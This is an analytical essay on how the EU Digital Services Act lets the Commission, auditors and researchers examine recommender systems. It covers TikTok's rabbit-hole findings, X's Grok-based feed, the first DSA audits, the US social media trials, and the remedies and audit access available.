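- Article 35 requires reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks. Its examples include testing and adapting the recommender.
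- Article 37 requires a yearly independent audit at the company's expense.
- Article 38 requires at least one version of each recommender that does not use profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of a person's data to predict things such as interests.

The statement that Article 27 requires can fit settings that rank posts differently. In the earlier example, lowering the reply weight from 5 to 2 reversed the order of two posts, but a company could describe both settings by saying, for instance, that replies are among its most important signals.

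Other articles determine who can look further.

| Who | Article | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 27, 38 | Description of the main parameters, and a feed without profiling |
| The public | 42 | Risk assessments and audit reports, minus parts the company removes as confidential |
| Vetted researchers | 40(4) | Non-public data needed to study systemic risks, on request |
| Yearly auditors | 37 | Relevant data, premises and answers to questions |
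| The national regulator where the company is based, and the Commission | 40(1), 40(3) | Data needed to check compliance, and explanations of how algorithms work and how the company tests them |
| The Commission | 69 | Inspections on the premises, including explanations of IT systems and algorithms |
| The Commission | 72 | Access to databases and algorithms, help from outside experts, and orders to keep documents |

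It is unclear whether researchers have a right to access source code. Bekavac and Mayer point out that Article 40(4) neither mentions nor excludes it.

The Commission can fine a company up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, and can add daily penalties if the company does not comply. ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, reportedly hoped for sales of up to $186 billion in 2025 (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). At that level, the largest possible fine would be about $11 billion.

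### Proving a breach without finding the cause

Suppose 40 per cent of the videos an app shows to some teenagers are about extreme dieting, and the app's yearly assessment does not mention this. To find a breach of Article 34, the Commission has to show that the risk was foreseeable and that the company did not properly assess how its recommender contributes to it. Logs of what the app showed and the text of the assessment could be enough to show this. The Commission does not have to show that any particular teenager became ill, or determine whether the network, the scoring formula or the users' own habits produced the 40 per cent.

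Researchers at the University of Luxembourg describe the legal issue as the system that amplifies harmful material rather than the individual video. This framing fits recommenders because each video in a rabbit hole may be harmless on its own.

Article 35 is harder to apply without causal evidence, because judging whether a measure is effective requires comparing what users see with and without it. The company can do this with a fairly simple experiment, switching the measure off for a random group and comparing their feeds with everyone else's. This doesn't require looking inside the network.

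A company could object that a duty to assess risks punishes poor paperwork, since a platform with a careless assessment would be in breach even if it did less harm than one with a thorough assessment. The objection has some force against Article 34 alone, but Article 35 also requires that the measures work. In *Social media addiction and the Digital Services Act*, Mbioh (2026) argues that the DSA treats addiction as the mechanical, linear result of particular interface features. If he is right, the Commission may target features that are easy to name, such as infinite scroll, and neglect how the recommender, the interface and the user's habits interact.

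### TikTok's two sets of findings

The Commission opened its investigation of TikTok in February 2024. On 6 February 2026, it reached the preliminary view that the app's addictive design breaches the DSA. It named infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the highly personalised recommender.

According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), TikTok's assessment disregarded important signs of compulsive use, including how long minors use the app at night and how often users open it. The Commission also considered TikTok's safeguards too weak, because users can easily dismiss the screen-time tools and parental controls take time and skill to set up. It relied on TikTok's assessments, internal data and documents, and answers to its questions, as well as published research and interviews with experts. It did not claim to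 have found a cause inside the recommender.

On 6 November 2026, the European Commission added preliminary findings about rabbit holes. According to its summary, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*, the more a user interacts with a type of content, the more similar content the feed recommends, which can be harmful when the content concerns sadness, isolation or body image. The summary gives no measurement of how often this happens.

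According to the Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok's 'For You' feed under scrutiny*, the Commission considers that TikTok's measures to vary recommendations do not reduce repetition enough, and that its algorithm gives viewing time more influence than users' explicit choices, such as pressing "not interested".

The claim about viewing time goes further than anything in the February findings, because it concerns how the system combines its signals. The experiment with cloned TikTok accounts does not settle it, since both watching a topic and pressing "not interested" changed the feed. Comparing the influence of the two signals requires the system's predictions as well as its scoring formula. In X's published formula, for example, a predicted 30 seconds of viewing adds 30 × 0.004 = 0.12 to a post's score, and a predicted 0.3 per cent chance of "not interested" subtracts 0.003 × 43.2 = 0.13.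 The two nearly cancel, although the weight on "not interested" is 10,800 times the size of the weight on viewing time.

TikTok rejects both sets of findings. In February, a spokesperson told Stokel-Walker that they were a "categorically false and entirely meritless depiction of our platform". In November, according to Cybernews' *EU finds TikTok's recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA*, the company told Reuters that the Commission had made statements that "distort our platform's architecture", but the company did not specify which ones.

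Centrum.cz's *Proč nás TikTok nepouští od obrazovky?*, a Czech article written after the November announcement, stresses that the findings are preliminary and that TikTok may respond to them. Before making a final decision, the Commission must also consult the European Board for Digital Services, on which it sits with the national regulators. Isola told Stokel-Walker that the process after preliminary findings took a year or more in an earlier case.

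### The evidence in TikTok's own assessment

Isola examined TikTok's 2025 risk assessment in a second article, *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (2026). TikTok calls rabbit holes "Concentrated Content". It acknowledges that recommendations based on past engagement may narrow what users see, and that repeated viewing may harm well-being even when every video complies with its rules. Meta concedes less. Isola found that its assessments for Facebook and Instagram mention mental well-being only in an introductory section and do not separately analyse engagement-driven design.

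TikTok's rating, however, does not show how large it considers the risk of rabbit holes to be. It places them in a category called Online Engagement Risks, together with extended use, social comparison and dangerous challenges, and gives the whole category one set of ratings:

| Rating | TikTok's assessment |
|---|---|
| Severity | Medium-High |
| Probability | Likely |
| Risk before safeguards | Medium-High |
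| Risk after safeguards | Medium |

A reader cannot tell whether rabbit holes are worse than the rest of the category, or whether the rating for 13-year-olds would differ from the one for adults. Isola also notes that TikTok says the risk to adults may arise from "the way some Adult Users use the Platform". TikTok thus attributes the risk to users, whereas Article 34 requires the company to consider the design of its recommender.

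TikTok's main safeguard is dispersion, in which its models avoid recommending a series of similar videos on certain themes. *Measuring Risk* (Chapman and Steinberg, Knight-Georgetown Institute, 2026) lists some of these themes, including borderline extreme dieting and narratives about mental health. TikTok does not disclose how much repetition it tolerates, only that it "adjusts risk tolerance based on the latest information".

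Rules that disperse similar videos can allow very different exposure, depending on their tolerance. A rule against two dieting videos in a row still allows 50 in every 100, while a limit of one in every ten allows 10. Even under the stricter limit, a teenager who watches 200 videos a day could see 20 about dieting.

TikTok's evidence does not test dispersion. TikTok reports that between the third quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025 it removed 20,766 videos under its suicide and self-harm policy and 57,325 under its dangerous activities policy after users complained. As Isola points out, dispersion applies to videos that TikTok allows, so the number of removed videos does not measure how often users see the allowed ones.

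TikTok also reports that 2,619,937 users in the EU had filtered out hashtags or keywords by March 2025. That is about 1.5 per cent of the 170 million EU users cited in Verfassungsblog's *Just One More Video…* (2026). This figure does not measure whether those users' feeds changed. Useful evidence would include the share of users who see more than a given number of videos on one theme in a day, with and without dispersion.

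The weakness extends beyond rabbit holes and TikTok. The civil-society organisation ECNL (2026) found that TikTok rates its remaining risk to fundamental rights as Medium without disclosing the assessment behind the rating. The European Board for Digital Services publishes a yearly overview of systemic risks across platforms, but HIIG's *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (2026) criticises the first overview as largely a descriptive compilation.

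### X and the move to a Grok-based feed

The Commission opened proceedings against X in December 2023. In January 2025, it requested internal documents about X's recommender and ordered the company to keep records of changes to the algorithm until the end of the year. In December 2025, it imposed the first fine under the DSA, €120 million, on X for other failings involving the design of the blue checkmark, the company's archive of advertisements and researchers' access to data.

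On 26 January 2026, six days after X published the code for Phoenix, the Commission opened an investigation into the use of Grok in the EU. It also extended the older proceedings to cover the risks of X's recommender, including the switch to a Grok-based system.

"Grok-based" can refer to Phoenix, which borrows its design from Grok-1, or to Grok itself, which labels posts. The Commission would need Phoenix's predictions and users' actual reactions to trace a harm to Phoenix, or the stored labels and Grok's error rates to trace it to Grok.

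A breach of Article 34 would be easier to prove. The Commission could ask X for the risk assessment it made before launching the new system. If the change was likely to have a critical effect on systemic risks and X had not assessed it in advance, the order of events would be enough to prove the breach.

The Commission has also investigated outsiders' manipulation of a recommender. After Romania's constitutional court annulled the 2024 presidential election, the Commission opened proceedings against TikTok, partly over coordinated accounts exploiting its recommender, according to EFF. In such a case the network may work as designed on false engagement data, so the evidence would be in the accounts and in TikTok's defences against them.

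### What the yearly audits tested

The first audit reports under Article 37 appeared in late 2024. The accounting firms EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of the first 19 audits (DSA Observatory, *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, 2025). *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) examines the reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, focusing on recommender choice, advertising to minors and advertising that uses sensitive data. The auditors applied the same rules to all four platforms but used markedly different methods and reached different outcomes.

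The auditors followed ISAE 3000, an international standard for checking information other than historical financial accounts. Solarova and colleagues describe five ways of gathering evidence under the standard. For the feed without profiling that Article 38 requires, they might look like this:

- Inspection: the auditor reads a sample of the code that should switch profiling off.
- Observation: the auditor watches an engineer switch it off.
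- Inquiry: the auditor asks managers how the setting works.
- Confirmation: the auditor asks a third party for corroboration.
- Re-performance: the auditor presses the switch and checks that the app registers the choice.

These checks suit a system whose behaviour stays the same from day to day, such as an approval process for payments. They show that a control exists but may not show whether the feed still depends on the user's history. Solarova and colleagues therefore propose audits with simulated users. For Article 38, an auditor could train one account on dieting videos and another on cooking, then switch both to the feed without profiling. Suppose that on that feed, two accounts with the same history share 80 of their next 100 videos, but the dieting and cooking accounts share only 45. The feed would then still be using something about the user's history.

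Explanations that platforms give their users can also mislead an audit. Solarova and colleagues cite research in which TikTok gave "You commented on similar videos" as the reason for recommending 34 per cent of the videos shown to accounts that had never commented. An auditor who accepted such explanations as proof that the company meets Article 27 would be relying on false information.

Different outcomes are unsurprising when the legal standard is loose. The DSA does not define which criteria are "most significant" for a recommender, and the Commission's audit rules require only that evidence be relevant, sufficient and reliable. Chapman (2025) writes in *From Ambiguity to Accountability* that, without clearer standards, an audit's value depends on which firm conducts it and how that firm defines its terms. Solarova and colleagues accept that rigid standards would not suit platforms that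 differ and keep changing.

Auditors seem to have been weakest on the duties that matter most for rabbit holes. Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, read most of the first reports and found auditors reluctant to interpret the law or assess systemic risks meaningfully, especially around recommenders. The companies also choose and pay their auditors, and X has already changed its own. A change of auditor makes results harder to compare from year to year, though it doesn't prove that the company wanted a more lenient verdict.

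interface, a European think tank, proposes building audits around specific scenarios. The auditor studies the platform, writes down a concrete risk, chooses a measurement and evaluates the result. One scenario might be that a 15-year-old who lingers on weight-loss videos sees them in more than a fifth of the next 200 recommendations. An auditor can test this with simulated accounts and repeat the test the following year, even if the company has replaced its network.

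### What plaintiffs blame in the US trials

In the United States, courts are considering whether platforms caused harm, which is a harder question than whether they assessed a risk. Federal judges have combined cases against Meta, Snap, TikTok and YouTube brought by families, school districts and more than 40 state attorneys general. California's state courts have combined similar claims. According to Chapman and Steinberg, trials began in early 2026, and Mark Zuckerberg and Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, testified in February. Snap and TikTok settled the first Californian case against them in January, just before trial, but hundreds of claims against both companies remained.

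The plaintiffs mainly blame design: infinite scroll, autoplay, the visibility of minors' accounts and recommenders that optimise for engagement. US law generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post, which gives plaintiffs a strong reason not to blame content. Their claims combine the interface and the recommender, so a successful claim would not necessarily show how much of the harm each caused.

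The internal documents released so far cover the interface and time spent in more detail than the recommender. Chapman and Steinberg acknowledge that the TikTok documents have not yet produced significant insights into recommender risks. However, these documents show that TikTok measured night-time use, which the Commission accuses it of omitting from its assessment. One internal study found that 19 per cent of users aged 13 to 15 and 25 per cent of those aged 16 or 17 were active between midnight and 5 a.m.

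They also show how TikTok judged its safeguards. A senior executive could accept the screen-time tools reducing the time that minors and excessive users spent on the app by 5 per cent. For the heaviest tenth of users aged 13 to 17, who spent more than 242 minutes a day on TikTok, that would be at least 12 minutes a day. In tests on random groups, the tools reduced minors' use by about 10 minutes on weekdays and 15 at weekends. TikTok therefore had the kind of evidence about effectiveness that its EU assessment lacks.

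These documents need careful reading because plaintiffs selected most of them, many are undated, and the defendants say they have not had a full opportunity to present their own evidence. Some figures also look mislabelled. Chapman and Steinberg report that 10 million users, presumably American minors, spent more than six hours a day on TikTok, and that the company classed them as its top 1 per cent. That implies about a billion users, so the figure probably covers all ages worldwide. Such mislabelling matters less for the tests of the screen-time tools, which compare groups within the same population.

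### From a finding to a remedy

Some remedies are rules that engineers can find in the code and auditors can test with a few accounts. In July 2026, for example, the European Commission reached the preliminary view that TikTok should stop recommending minors' videos to other users through the For You feed. TikTok already excludes videos by users under 16 and would have to extend the rule to those aged 16 and 17.

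The remedies proposed in November are much less specific. The Commission suggests relying more on users' explicit preferences, making controls easier to use, testing the algorithm regularly, and disabling viewing time as a signal for recommendations. Viewing time can enter a recommender in at least three places, and removing it from one leaves others:

| Change | What remains |
|---|---|
| Remove predicted viewing time from the scoring formula | The network still knows which videos the user watched and can use them to predict likes |
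| Remove viewing times from the user's history | The formula still favours videos that the network expects the user to watch for long, judging by likes and other data |
| Stop training the network to predict viewing time | The history may still contain viewing times, and the network can use them to predict other actions |

Even removing all three might not reduce the number of rabbit holes. The feed would depend more on likes, comments and shares, and Facebook's experience with "meaningful social interactions" suggests that rewarding those can cause other problems. Changes to the ranking would also help little if the repetition came mainly from retrieval, which might fetch mostly dieting videos for someone who had liked a few. The Commission would therefore need to know which change reduces repetition, and the quickest way to find out is for TikTok to test each one on a random group of users.

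Retraining can also undo a fix, depending on where engineers make it. Suppose users finish 30 per cent of the dieting videos they see, and engineers edit the network's parameters so that it predicts 20 per cent. The edit moves these videos down the feed but makes the predictions less accurate, raising the average cross-entropy loss from 0.611 to 0.639, so every later round of training on the log pushes the prediction back towards 30 per cent. On a system that trains continuously, the edit may fade without anyone deciding to remove it.

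Turning down an internal feature while the model runs avoids this particular problem, but only until further training moves the feature. A limit on dieting videos applied after ranking is more durable, but it depends on a classifier to recognise them, and creators can evade the classifier by changing their wording.

After a decision that a company has breached Article 34 or 35, Article 75 requires the company to submit an action plan that includes an independent audit of its measures. An order that set a limit on repetition and required regular tests would be more likely to stay effective after retraining than one that named a signal or a component. It would also let engineers choose the fix, which suits a regulator that cannot tell why the network behaves as it does.

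### How much access auditors need

Casper and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors need to do more than submit inputs and read outputs. There are too many possible inputs to try, so rare failures stay hidden, and outputs seldom reveal why a system fails. Auditors with the parameters can compute gradients and intervene on internal activity. Casper and colleagues also call for "outside-the-box" access to documentation, code, data, deployment details and the results of internal tests. Bekavac and Mayer cite the argument in support of auditing recommender code.

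An auditor can try only a tiny fraction of a recommender's possible inputs. For example, the small published version of Phoenix takes up to 127 past posts, and the demonstration has about 537,000 posts to choose from, which allows more than 10⁷⁰⁰ different histories. Logs of real users' histories help because they show which inputs actually occur.

Present evidence for giving auditors access to parameters is weaker, since that access often helped little in the tests with planted objectives. A recommender auditor would probably learn more from logs, past settings and the results of the company's own experiments. Parameters become important when the auditor needs to explain a failure, or to check whether a fix changes the cause or only hides it.

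Platforms reply that wider access would expose trade secrets and help people manipulate the feed. Manipulation is a real danger, as the Romanian case suggests. Both are good arguments against publishing everything, but weaker ones against showing it to auditors or Commission experts who are bound to secrecy. Article 40 already lets a platform object to a researcher's request on grounds of security or trade secrets, but the platform must then propose another way to provide suitable data.

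The table lists questions an auditor might ask and the evidence needed to answer them. The last column gives one reading of the DSA, and the Commission or the courts may disagree on the less clear cases.

| Audit question | Location | Evidence needed | Access needed | Does current law give it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the feed without profiling ignore the user's history? | Code, configuration | Feeds of accounts with different histories | Ordinary accounts | Yes, for anyone the platform lets run test accounts |
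| Does viewing time outweigh "not interested"? | Scoring formula, parameters | Score weights and predictions for the same videos | Configuration and logged predictions | Yes, for the Commission and yearly auditors |
| How often do users see one harmful theme repeatedly? | Whole system | Sequences of videos shown, with checked theme labels | Logs of what users saw | Yes, for the Commission; for vetted researchers on request |
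| Does dispersion reduce repetition? | Filters and rules after ranking | Random groups with and without it | Results of company experiments | Yes if the results exist; the DSA gives no express power to order a new experiment |
| Does the network overestimate interest in a theme? | Parameters, training data | Predicted and actual reactions | Logs, including some randomly chosen videos | Partly: the company may not have shown any videos at random |
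| Which internal feature produces the error? | Internal features | Patching with matched histories and random controls | A copy of the model that the auditor can run | Probably, for the Commission under Article 72; unclear for researchers |
| Did the feed change users' tastes? | Feedback loop | Groups kept on different recommenders for months | Records of long experiments | Only if the company ran them |
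| What caused a harm last year? | Any | The model, settings and logs from that time | Dated copies | Partly: companies must keep documents supporting their risk assessments for three years, but the DSA doesn't name model copies |

The Commission can close part of the gap in the last row by using Article 72 to order a company to keep documents. It did so for X's recommender in 2025, but such an order cannot recover a copy of the model the company has already overwritten.
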